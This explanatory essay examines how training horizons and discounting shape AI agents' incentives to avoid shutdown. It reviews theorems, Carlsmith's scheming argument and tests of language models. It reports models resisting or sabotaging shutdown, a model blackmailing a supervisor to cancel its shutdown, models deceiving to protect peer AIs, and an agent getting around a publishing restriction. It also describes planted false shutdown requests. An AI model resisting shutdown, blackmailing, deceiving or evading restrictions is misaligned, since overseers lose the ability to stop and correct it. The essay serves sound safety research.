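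*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead lets episodes run past their nominal limit, so that the program can observe later rewards directly. This still leaves out rewards after the extra steps, but discounting limits their total even if the task would never end. If the largest possible reward is 1 point per step, keeping the omitted total below 1 point takes 22 extra steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. This method also teaches the agent to value rewards after the nominal limit.

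### Emergency stops

The same choice arises when a person stops an agent before it finishes. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can trigger an emergency stop that ends the episode. The study fine-tunes an existing policy by adding a "residual" reward for whatever the designers want to change.

When the researchers coded the stop as termination, the policy learned to avoid interventions even with the residual reward fixed at zero. It also moved so far from its original behaviour that its success rate collapsed. According to the researchers, ending early deprives the policy of all later reward, and this loss outweighs everything else in the objective. The researchers had not penalised the policy for being stopped, so this is unusually direct evidence that an agent can learn to avoid interruption only because training treats interruption as the end of all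 reward.

The researchers therefore coded the stop as truncation, so the episode ends but the program still uses the estimated value of the next state. For a robot that earns 1 point per step with γ = 0.99, this keeps in the target the 99 points of later reward that termination would remove. The robot therefore has no reason to avoid the stop for the sake of later reward but, as with utility indifference, it also has no reason to keep the stop button working.

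## Do trained agents keep the horizon they were trained with?

A designer sets the training horizon, the span of reward that training counts, by choosing the discount factor, the length of an episode and how the software treats its end. The learned horizon, the span of outcomes that the trained agent acts to influence, can differ. For example, Pardo and colleagues' one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million. A bounded task therefore removes an agent's stake in survival only if the agent's learned horizon ends with the task, and a high discount factor creates a large stake only if the agent learns to look that far ahead.

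### Goals that fit the training data

The same training can fit several goals. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the rewards didn't favour the goal the researchers wanted.

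Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use this example to define the training-compatible goal set. It contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action was best in each state it visited during training. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals, each with equal probability, and ask what it will do in a new situation where it can shut down.

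Suppose the parcel robot trained in one office building and its owner moves it to another. It can shut down, which gives it the reward for being off once, or it can go to one of the rooms. No reward is negative. Like Turner and colleagues' visit distributions, the proof uses a discounted count of the robot's visits to a room:

V = Σ_{t≥1} γ^(t−1) × Pr(the robot is in the room at step t)

If the robot reaches a room at step d and stays there, V = γ^(d−1)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, a room reached on the fifth step has a V of 6.56. Suppose being off gives 20 points, the room gives 2 points per step and everywhere else gives nothing. The room is then worth about 13 points, so the robot shuts down. With the two rewards swapped, the room is worth about 131 points and being off is worth 2, so the robot stays on.

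The robot never visited either state in training, so both goals fit its training equally well. Whenever V is above 1, this swap turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. If n rooms have a V above 1, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. So among goals that favour one option over the other, at least n out of every n+1 favour avoiding shutdown.

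Raising γ increases n because more distant rooms then satisfy the condition. The table is for a row of 100 rooms, each one step farther than the last, and the robot can stay in any of them.

| γ | Rooms with V above 1 | Smallest share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 95.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.0% |

The result depends heavily on how the model treats shutdown. Krakovna and Kramár count the reward for being off only once, whereas Turner and colleagues count it on every step. If the robot received that reward on every step, being off would have a visit count at least as high as any room's. The swap would then work only for rooms that the robot could enter immediately and never leave.

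The assumption that no reward is negative matters just as much. Suppose every state gives −1, −2 or −3 points. At γ = 0.99, shutting down loses at most 3 points, while continuing to run loses about 100 or more, so shutdown is better under every permutation of the rewards.

The new situation also has to be very unfamiliar. The theorem assumes that the robot can't get back from it to any state it visited in training, and that the shutdown state is new too. If the designer had often shut the robot down during training, the training data would limit the value that being off could have, and the swap might produce a goal that no longer fitted that data. A swap could also change the best action in training if the robot could have reached the new building from the old one, which the theorem's stated assumptions don't rule out.

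Thorstad's objection to counting permutations applies here too, because training may favour some compatible goals over others. Krakovna and Kramár describe the random choice of goal as a simplifying assumption and call for work on how likely it is to hold. Their theorem still improves on counting all possible goals, since it shows that good behaviour in training needn't rule out shutdown avoidance elsewhere. But it doesn't test whether the agent keeps its horizon, because the goals in the set differ in their rewards but all have the same γ.

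### When accepting shutdown survives a change of environment

The results can be more reassuring when the environment changes less. Gunter and colleagues, including Krakovna, study agents that accept shutdown in one environment and then move to a similar one. They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric, which treats two states as close if they give similar rewards and have similar probabilities of leading to states that are also close.

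Suppose every policy whose value is within ε of the best shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best shuts down in fewer than N+1 steps on average, provided that it doesn't "play dead". For example, if nearly optimal parcel robots switch off an average of fewer than 20 steps after finishing their round, then after a slight rearrangement of the corridors, nearly optimal robots that don't play dead will average fewer than 21.

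Playing dead means entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but which the agent can leave. Suppose the new building has a sleep mode that gives the robot almost the same reward as being off, with a small chance of waking. Sleep and shutdown are nearly identical under the metric, yet a robot that chooses sleep may never shut down. An arbitrarily small change can introduce such a state, so a designer has to check for it separately.

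The theorem about near-optimal policies requires a known reward function. Gunter and colleagues point out that the objective needn't reflect human values, as long as it encourages shutdown, for example by discounting the future steeply. But they say the theorem doesn't solve the problem of an agent learning a different objective from the one used in training. So a designer who trains an agent with a low γ can't use the theorem to prove that the agent learned to be short-sighted.

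Their second result avoids this difficulty because it concerns behaviour instead of goals. It treats a language model as a fixed policy that chooses one piece of text at a time, and limits how quickly the chance of shutting down can fall as the model's inputs change. This could help if the inputs after release stay close to those in testing, but it doesn't cover the distant situations Krakovna and Kramár have in mind.

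Even where these guarantees apply, they cover only whether the agent eventually shuts down. An agent that resists a shutdown request and switches itself off later can still satisfy the basic definition. Designers can tighten the definition by counting only certain outcomes as safe, such as shutting down within five minutes of starting work.

### Far-sighted behaviour from training with γ = 0

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that training with γ = 0 can still produce agents that give up reward now to get more later. They built a small test in which an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

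| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected on the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated on the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by 1 point on the next step, whatever the agent did before. An agent should therefore cooperate if its γ is above 0.5 and defect if it is below. Always cooperating earns 0 points per step and always defecting earns −0.5, so an agent that looks ahead can earn more. An agent with γ = 0 passes the test if it defects despite this.

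Agents trained with γ = 0 by a standard method called REINFORCE almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of them with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The ranking used only each learner's reward on the last step of the interval. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each one still trained with γ = 0.

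This happens because the process tends to copy cooperators. On the step that counts, a learner that always cooperates earns 0 points, while one that always defects earns −0.5. A learner that defects for the first time on that step earns 0.5, more than either, but it loses this advantage one step later.

To separate the possible causes, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer process that maximised total reward over the last T steps. The agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1, which shows that a longer span in the outer process is enough to produce the effect. But population-based training also led to cooperation when it selected after every step. The researchers suggest that it relied on a correlation between steps, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too and is collecting the benefit.

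The same correlation can mislead an agent with no outer process. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But the agent tends to repeat its last action, so it mostly sees defection after defection, which earns −0.5, and cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time.

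The Q-learning result is fragile because it appeared only when the researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as though it had just cooperated. Without this set-up, the agent always learned to defect. The evidence from population-based training is better because it didn't depend on a special start.

None of these agents had an off switch, but staying operational often has the same structure as cooperating in this test. Suppose a designer trains twenty parcel robots with γ = 0, so that none of them gains by recharging. But each evening the designer copies the robots that made the most deliveries in the last hour. Only robots that happened to recharge are still working by then, so more of the next day's robots will recharge. The copying selects for survival even though no robot's own training rewards it.

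Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. They moved the learners between copies of the environment on every step, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to the next learner to arrive. This reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without population-based training, though cooperation still reached as much as 20 per cent with ten learners and selection on every step.

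Context swapping didn't work in a more complicated simulation, where a system recommended news articles and learned to predict what users would click. Population-based training made the system's predictions more accurate, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The researchers think swapping suits this environment badly because the copies end up with different users, who need different recommendations. A remedy that keeps agents short-sighted in a small test may therefore fail in a larger system.

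### Two meanings of "episode"

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) describes this gap between what a designer intends and what training rewards by distinguishing two kinds of episode. The intuitive episode is the natural unit that the designer calls an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the span over which training directly pressures the agent to care about the results of its actions. It extends only as far as the consequences that influence the updates to the agent.

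If a training run lasts from January to July, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, because consequences after July can't affect the training. The incentivised episode may be much shorter, but calling each day an episode doesn't limit it to a day. In the twenty-robot example, the intuitive episode is a single step, but the evening selection rewards robots for what they did hours earlier.

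Language models are a less obvious example. Carlsmith notes that training a transformer, the standard design for these models, rewards computations at one position partly for helping with predictions at later positions. Training therefore directly pressures the model to prepare for more than its next prediction, even though a designer might think of predicting each word or part of a word as a separate task.

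Outer selection can extend the incentivised episode further. Suppose developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed reward in earlier games to play the last one better would have an advantage. Researchers add another layer of selection when they try many training methods and keep the most successful, but Carlsmith expects such layers to have a much weaker effect than the direct updates.

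These cases change what training rewards. An agent could also learn goals that extend beyond the incentivised episode. *Scheming AIs* is mainly about this possibility, because an agent with such goals might behave well in training to gain power afterwards.

### Why a goal might outlast the episode

Carlsmith's simplest argument is that goals don't come with time limits. If developers give a model five minutes to solve a mathematics problem, it may learn the goal of solving the problem without learning to drop that goal after five minutes. The time limit would be an extra thing for the model to learn.

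Suppose the parcel robot trains one day at a time, and nothing it does on one day affects the next. The goals "deliver as many parcels as possible today" and "deliver as many parcels as possible" then lead to the same actions and the same reward in training, but they could give the robot different stakes in survival. At closing time, the robot has no stake under the first goal. Under the second, with no discounting and 100 more days of forty deliveries ahead, its stake is 4,000 parcels.

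Uncertainty about time could make the longer goal more likely. The training horizon is in calendar time, but an agent may learn to measure time in simulated steps, keystrokes or words. A goal limited to 100 keystrokes could last for weeks if the agent had to wait for a person to reply between keystrokes.

Developers might also encourage long-term goals deliberately. A company that wants an AI to increase profits over several years can reward it today for decisions that seem likely to do so. If the company judges these decisions well enough, an agent that aims at long-term profit could earn the most reward in each short episode. The approval in MONA could also encourage long-term goals if the overseer favours actions for their long-term value.

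Carlsmith, however, points out that training doesn't reward an agent for caring about what happens after the episode, and penalises it whenever it gives up reward within the episode for something later. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a problem would score badly if it spent them writing a public appeal for somebody to solve it within the next century.

Designers can deliberately offer such choices. For example, they could let the parcel robot skip one delivery today to make ten more possible tomorrow. A robot that cares only about today's deliveries declines. One that cares about all deliveries accepts and earns less reward today, so training weakens that goal. This would distinguish two robots that ordinary training treats the same.

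The test is less dependable once the robot understands that it is in training, because it might decline the extra deliveries to stop training from changing its goal. It has little reason to do this unless it expects the change to reduce the number of parcels delivered in the long run. Carlsmith therefore sees the most promise in testing before an agent understands its situation.

Training itself may also lengthen the agent's horizon, because an agent with a distant goal may try to score well to avoid being modified. But training usually changes a model in small steps, each of which has to improve its reward, and a slightly longer horizon might not give the model any reason to behave differently. Carlsmith compares this to trying to turn a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting his brain. He doesn't rule out that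 training could lengthen the horizon this way, since small changes to a system with very many parameters can have unexpected results.

Evolution is an ambiguous precedent. It never selected people for their effects a trillion years from now, yet some people care about that future. But many who think carefully about their values still choose short-term goals. An agent seems more likely to develop long-term goals the less often training makes it choose between reward now and results later. Even if its learned horizon matches the incentivised episode, a long episode can still give it many reasons to protect itself. Carlsmith notes that an agent could hide its faults to keep people from shutting it down before the episode ends.

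### Rewarding steps towards shutdown

An agent can also acquire a reason to stay operational by learning the wrong rewards, even if it has the horizon its designer intended. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study agents that learn their rewards from people's choices. People often choose a state because of what it leads to. If training treats the choice as evidence that the state is good in itself, the agent learns to value a means as an end.

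They describe the learned reward r̂ as a mixture of the true reward r and the value V* under the best policy:

c r̂ + k = (1−β)r + βV*

Here c is a positive constant that only rescales the learned reward, and k is any constant and only shifts it. β, between 0 and 1, measures how far reward and value are conflated in the learned reward.

In their main example, an agent starts in a common state that gives no reward. Each attempt to leave has probability ε of moving it to an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1. From there, it can stay for any length of time or move to the goal, which gives a reward of M and returns it to the start.

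With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy averages about 0.97 points per step. Suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate state 5 points instead of −1. An agent that maximises average reward will stay there for 5 points per step, because repeatedly going on to the goal would average only about 1. Its average under the true reward is −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion has this effect when M is large enough and ε small enough. With these numbers, a β of just over 2 per cent is sufficient.

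They then apply the idea to a case where a person's final goal is for the agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown have value for that person, so the agent may learn to reward the steps themselves. It could then stay on to keep taking them.

For example, the owner of the parcel robot wants it to return to its dock and switch off. From the owner's choices, the robot learns a reward of 1 point for each step at the dock and a one-time reward of 10 points for switching off. Waiting forever is worth 1/(1−γ) points, so the robot switches off if γ is below 0.9 and waits if γ is above 0.9. At γ = 0.99, waiting is worth 100 points.

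A far-sighted agent could plausibly stay on against its owner's wishes in this way, but Marklund and colleagues support the shutdown case only with an argument, without a theorem or an experiment. An earlier study by other researchers provides some evidence for the general pattern. In that study, an agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with rewards based on human feedback. It climbed a ladder on the way to a key, then stayed at the top rung collecting learned reward instead of finishing the level.

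### Experiments that vary the training horizon

Researchers could directly test whether the training horizon affects self-protection by training otherwise identical agents with different discount factors or episode lengths, then letting each one give up some reward to avoid shutdown. A limited search for such experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none. The MONA experiments vary the horizon but have no off switch, and the DReST experiments let agents delay shutdown but vary the reward function rather than the horizon.

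In the closest further experiment, agents' choices can end an episode early. Maass and Janzen (2026), in *Completion vs Optimality*, simulated a bricklayer's career of 49 yearly steps, which should end at 65. The agent divides its time among seven activities and decides how hard to work. Too much effort damages its knees, and the career ends early if the main activity takes up less than 15 per cent of its time over five years.

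The agent was trained with γ = 1, so losing later working years counted in full. It still left the career at an average age of 27.8. In a second version, training continued past the point where the career would have ended, and the agent received a penalty for spending too little time on the main activity. This gave it experience of later years, but under the normal rules it left even earlier, at 24.7 on average.

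With training horizons of 13, 20, 30 and 49 years, the agents reached 65 in every run only when the researchers fixed how the agents divided their time and let them choose just their effort. So a long horizon in the objective doesn't guarantee that an agent learns to stay operational. But Maass and Janzen hid the record of how the agent had divided its time, so the agent couldn't see how close it was to the limit. An agent that could see an approaching shutdown might learn to avoid it more easily.

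Studies of language-model agents suggest that the length of training episodes can affect how long an agent persists. For example, *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) compares limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps for training agents that carry out tasks on websites. The agent trained with the 5-step limit often stopped too early in later tests, even though it could have continued for much longer. The longer limits slowed learning but led to better results on complex tasks that required exploration.

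*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports the opposite problem in agents that work by typing computer commands. On one text-editing task, a model trained with a shorter horizon succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13.0 turns on average. A model trained with a horizon twice as long succeeded in three of eight and averaged 23.1 turns. On another task, the longer-horizon model often produced a working program, then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting problem.

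Both studies support the idea that agents learn habits about how long to continue. But carrying on with a task is different from resisting a person who wants to stop it. Eight attempts are also too few to measure the effect's size, and the agent that kept correcting its program may simply have been bad at recognising when it had finished.

More reinforcement learning also doesn't necessarily make a model more inclined to protect itself. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses 76 tasks to test successive training stages of OLMo-3, an open language model, for subgoals such as gaining power. The model showed such behaviour on ten more tasks after preference training than before it. After reinforcement learning, the final model showed it on ten fewer tasks than before preference training. The study compares stages of training, so it can't separate the effect of the horizon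 from everything else that changed between them.

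## What tests of language-model agents show about task length and shutdown

The formulas for an agent's stake in survival fit language models only loosely. A language model has no discount factor and receives no reward while it is running. It picks each token (a word or part of a word) using probabilities it learned in training. The discount factor and episode length used in training can therefore affect its behaviour only by shaping what it learned.

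Current training hardly uses discounting. In a survey of the field, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that researchers commonly set γ to 1 because episodes have a finite length. An episode is one complete response, so on paper the task is bounded, and the reward typically comes only at the end, for example for a correct final answer. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which every token before the last earns zero and the model then enters a state that gives no further reward.

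Without discounting, the length of such a task does not by itself change how much a model expects to lose from a shutdown. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, the undiscounted return equals the chance of success. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of finishing correctly, and a shutdown would leave it with no answer. The expected loss from a shutdown is 0.8 points whether the model has 1,000 or 10,000 tokens left to write. With γ = 0.999 per token, the expected loss would be about 0.29 points with 1,000 tokens left and 0.00004 with 10,000.

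One experiment in *GEM* (2025) is an exception to current practice. A small language model had to guess a number between 1 and 50, and learned after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Training with a lower γ reduced the number of turns towards the five or six needed to find the number by repeatedly halving the range. A discount factor can therefore influence how long a language-model agent carries on, although this game had no off switch. *GEM* adds that this incentive to finish sooner doesn't work with GRPO, a widely used training method, and that earlier projects adjusted the maximum number of turns instead.

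Once a model has been trained, users describe its tasks in words and rarely mention points. Whether the model treats an interrupted task as a loss then depends on the goals and habits it learned, so researchers have to test for this.

### A list of maths problems

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen leading models on a bounded task, a list of maths problems that each model requested one at a time. Thorstad calls the test the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Partway through the list, each model received a warning that its next request would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

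According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests lowered the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if that interfered with the task, it still resisted 67 per cent of the time. When they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, the rate fell to 2 per cent.

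These results don't contradict the view that an agent has nothing to protect once a bounded task is finished, because the models still had problems to solve. Thorstad similarly finds the initial resistance unsurprising, because the models had a job to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

### What clearer instructions changed

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown partway through would also waste its work on the problems it had already solved. They varied the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, and ran each version 1,000 times.

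| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over the task, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request after the model submits its answers | 100% |

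They also gave the last three versions to o3 and o4-mini, and each model complied in all of about 500 runs. The true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent when there are no failures in 1,000 runs, and below 0.6 per cent when there are none in 500.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit the answers early. Gemini's compliance rate in the top row is 7 per cent, but the other 93 per cent of runs therefore weren't all sabotage. Gemini also sometimes made no request because it interpreted that as the way to accept the shutdown. The explanation of how to comply removed this misunderstanding, which accounts for part of the improvement.

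Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Schlatter and colleagues' results that future AI will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. The task involved no significant harm, it was a single task in a single study, Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance, and clearer instructions removed it in the DeepMind test. The point about Grok 4 is weaker than it looks because it describes the results after the researchers had told the models to comply. Without that instruction, which users won't always include, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted at least 88 per cent of the time.

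### Finishing the task, misreading instructions or valuing survival

The maths results could mean that the models were trying to finish their task, misunderstood what their users wanted, or valued staying on for its own sake.

The explanation that the models valued their own survival fits the results worst. A model that valued its survival would still have had something to lose after submitting its answers, yet all three models complied with shutdown at that point under the original instructions. Compliance under the threat of being wiped and replaced is weaker evidence, because the models were also clearly instructed to comply. It shows only that any wish to survive counted for less than those instructions.

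The other two explanations are hard to separate, because unclear instructions cause resistance only if the model has some reason to continue. Gemini's written reasoning supports both. When it didn't comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning referred to the need to complete its main task, or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89 per cent of those runs, the reasoning also included speculation that the shutdown notice might be part of the challenge.

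The most plausible account combines the two. On this account, the models had learned to finish tasks and gave finishing more weight than a shutdown notice unless somebody made the priority clear. A member of the team behind the original test has said that they and Nanda both attribute the resistance substantially to something like a drive to complete tasks. Such a drive gives a model an instrumental reason to stay on that lasts only as long as the task. The success of clear instructions doesn't show that this reason was absent, since a parcel robot with 10 points at stake would also accept shutdown if disobeying an instruction lost it 20.

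An unfinished task explains models' behaviour less well in some other tests. In an experiment that Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In a variant without an assigned goal, most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail, even though, according to the emails, the replacement would have the same goals. In theory, an agent gains nothing by staying operational if its replacement would pursue the same goals equally well. But some models doubted the emails' claim about the replacement, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive, poor reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

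According to the OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its monitor of AI incidents, researchers at two Californian universities found that newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, also used deception to prevent the shutdown of other AI systems, without instructions to do so. Neither wanting to finish one's own task nor valuing one's own survival obviously explains this, so the finding is a poor basis for choosing between those two explanations of shutdown resistance.

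### Newer models on real tasks

The high rates in the maths test come from models released in 2025. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models. It inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents at work and asked each model to respond. The recordings came from software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), tasks done by typing computer commands (Terminal-Bench 2), and real conversations with software developers (SWE-chat). A model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator.

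Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, later models from the companies behind GPT-5 and Grok 4, never exceeded 0.4 per cent. We therefore shouldn't use the rates of 88 to 95 per cent to describe current models. But we can't treat the difference as a measured improvement, because the newer test used different tasks, gave the models an explicit way to stop and included the signature check.

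Biyani and colleagues also ran trials without the signature check, and others in which they planted a false shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent was reading. The correct response to a false request was to continue the task. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
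|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests but none of the requests it could verify, so a single rate would be misleading. Its refusals look more like caution about strangers than resistance to its operators. The kind of test matters too. The news article *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the assessor Concordia AI found DeepSeek V4 Pro interfering with its shutdown in 40 per cent of relevant tests without added guardrails.

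On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature, so doubt about who sent the request doesn't explain every failure. Some failures may be mistakes, since in 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses that the researchers labelled, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. Others are consistent with the model trying to finish its task. Kimi K3 confirmed one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had completed a repair but not yet submitted it. An agent rewarded on completion would lose the most from a shutdown at that point.

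A separate AI model sorted the reasons that models gave for carrying on.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

Stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the effects of wording the requests differently are consistent with them. With the signature check available, models complied most often when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the work. Cancellation removes the value of finishing, so a model that cares about the task no longer has that reason to continue. On SWE-chat, 0.3 per cent of responses to this message were non-compliant, compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain request to stop. However, the rate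 was also low, at 0.4 per cent, when a human overseer ordered a halt without cancelling the task, so authority seems to matter as well as the value of the work.

The effect of the request's timing differed between benchmarks. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent for requests early in the recording to 1.2 per cent for those near the end, and claims that the work was nearly finished became more common. We would expect this of an agent rewarded on completion if its chance of success rises as the work advances. On Terminal-Bench, the rate peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end. Qwen accounted for much of this pattern, as its responses showed less suspicion of requests that came later in the recordings. Biyani and colleagues measured position by counting messages, so a request halfway through a recording may not come halfway through the work.

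### Persistence in long tasks

A model that works for days meets more obstacles than one that answers a single question. OpenAI gave its staff limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, and describes the results in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them. This model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways around the restriction.

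In one case, the model spent about an hour finding a way to publish a result outside the company. The user had told it to share results only internally, but the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to publish them. As in the maths test, the model had conflicting instructions and followed the one that completed the task as written.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. It also found that its models retained their instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to retain instructions better kept them following those instructions for longer. OpenAI reported seeing no serious evasion of safeguards in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

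The incidents that OpenAI describes don't include resistance to shutdown. Persistence means that an agent keeps trying when something blocks its task, while a stake in survival gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. An agent can have either without the other. For example, a parcel robot might try fifty doors to reach the mail room and still switch off as soon as somebody asked.

An agent with only a small reason to stay operational can still become more dangerous if it is persistent. If each attempt to get around a safeguard has a 2 per cent chance of success, an agent that tries fifty times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An agent may also carry on because it no longer remembers an instruction to accept shutdown, even though it has no more reason to survive than before.

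### Whether long tasks make errors less consistent

A large stake in survival should lead an agent to protect itself fairly reliably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models' errors look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like random failures. They ran each question or task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

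Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent.

If a model chooses the wrong answer to a two-answer question in a fraction p of runs, its squared bias is 2p² and its variance is 2p(1−p), so the squared-error version of error-incoherence is 1−p. If we treat the maths test as one such question with compliance as the right answer, resistance in 88 to 95 per cent of runs gives an error-incoherence of 0.05 to 0.12, which means those models resisted consistently. A model that resisted in 2 per cent of runs would score 0.98, but its operators might still care a great deal about those runs.

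Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, including some about the model's own survival. Across these tasks, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In an example chosen for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every run of a question about being disconnected.

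Harder tasks also take longer, so the researchers compared runs of the same task. Runs with more actions than the median scored about the same as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. This doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency, because a model that becomes confused may take longer. A larger reasoning budget, which lets a model think for longer, made most models' errors slightly more consistent.

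Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably over many steps.

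These findings weaken the inference that an agent with a longer task will try harder to survive, but they are compatible with the kind of persistence OpenAI observed. Error-incoherence compares separate runs, so an agent could score high by pursuing a different wrong plan in each run, even if it stuck to each plan for hours. Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks had no serious flaw in the training objective, and they expect consistent errors to dominate when there is such a flaw. The models they used are now well behind the strongest ones, so someone would need to repeat the measurements on newer models.

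### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these tests varies every factor that should matter in theory. Researchers could do so by giving a model the same kind of work and independently changing the length of the task, when the model earns credit, and whether another task follows.

Suppose a model checks a list of either 10 or 100 invoices, and each list is worth 100 points in total. The model earns the points either invoice by invoice or only when it submits the complete list. Afterwards it has either nothing more to do or a second list, also worth 100 points, that nobody else will check. Researchers would ask it to shut down either halfway through the first list or just after submitting it. Suppose also that being off is worth 0, the submitted score is final and the model is sure to succeed. An undiscounted agent would then have the following stakes.

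| Credit | Second list | Stake halfway through | Stake after submitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| For each invoice | No | 50 | 0 |
| On completion | No | 100 | 0 |
| For each invoice | Yes | 150 | 100 |
| On completion | Yes | 200 | 100 |

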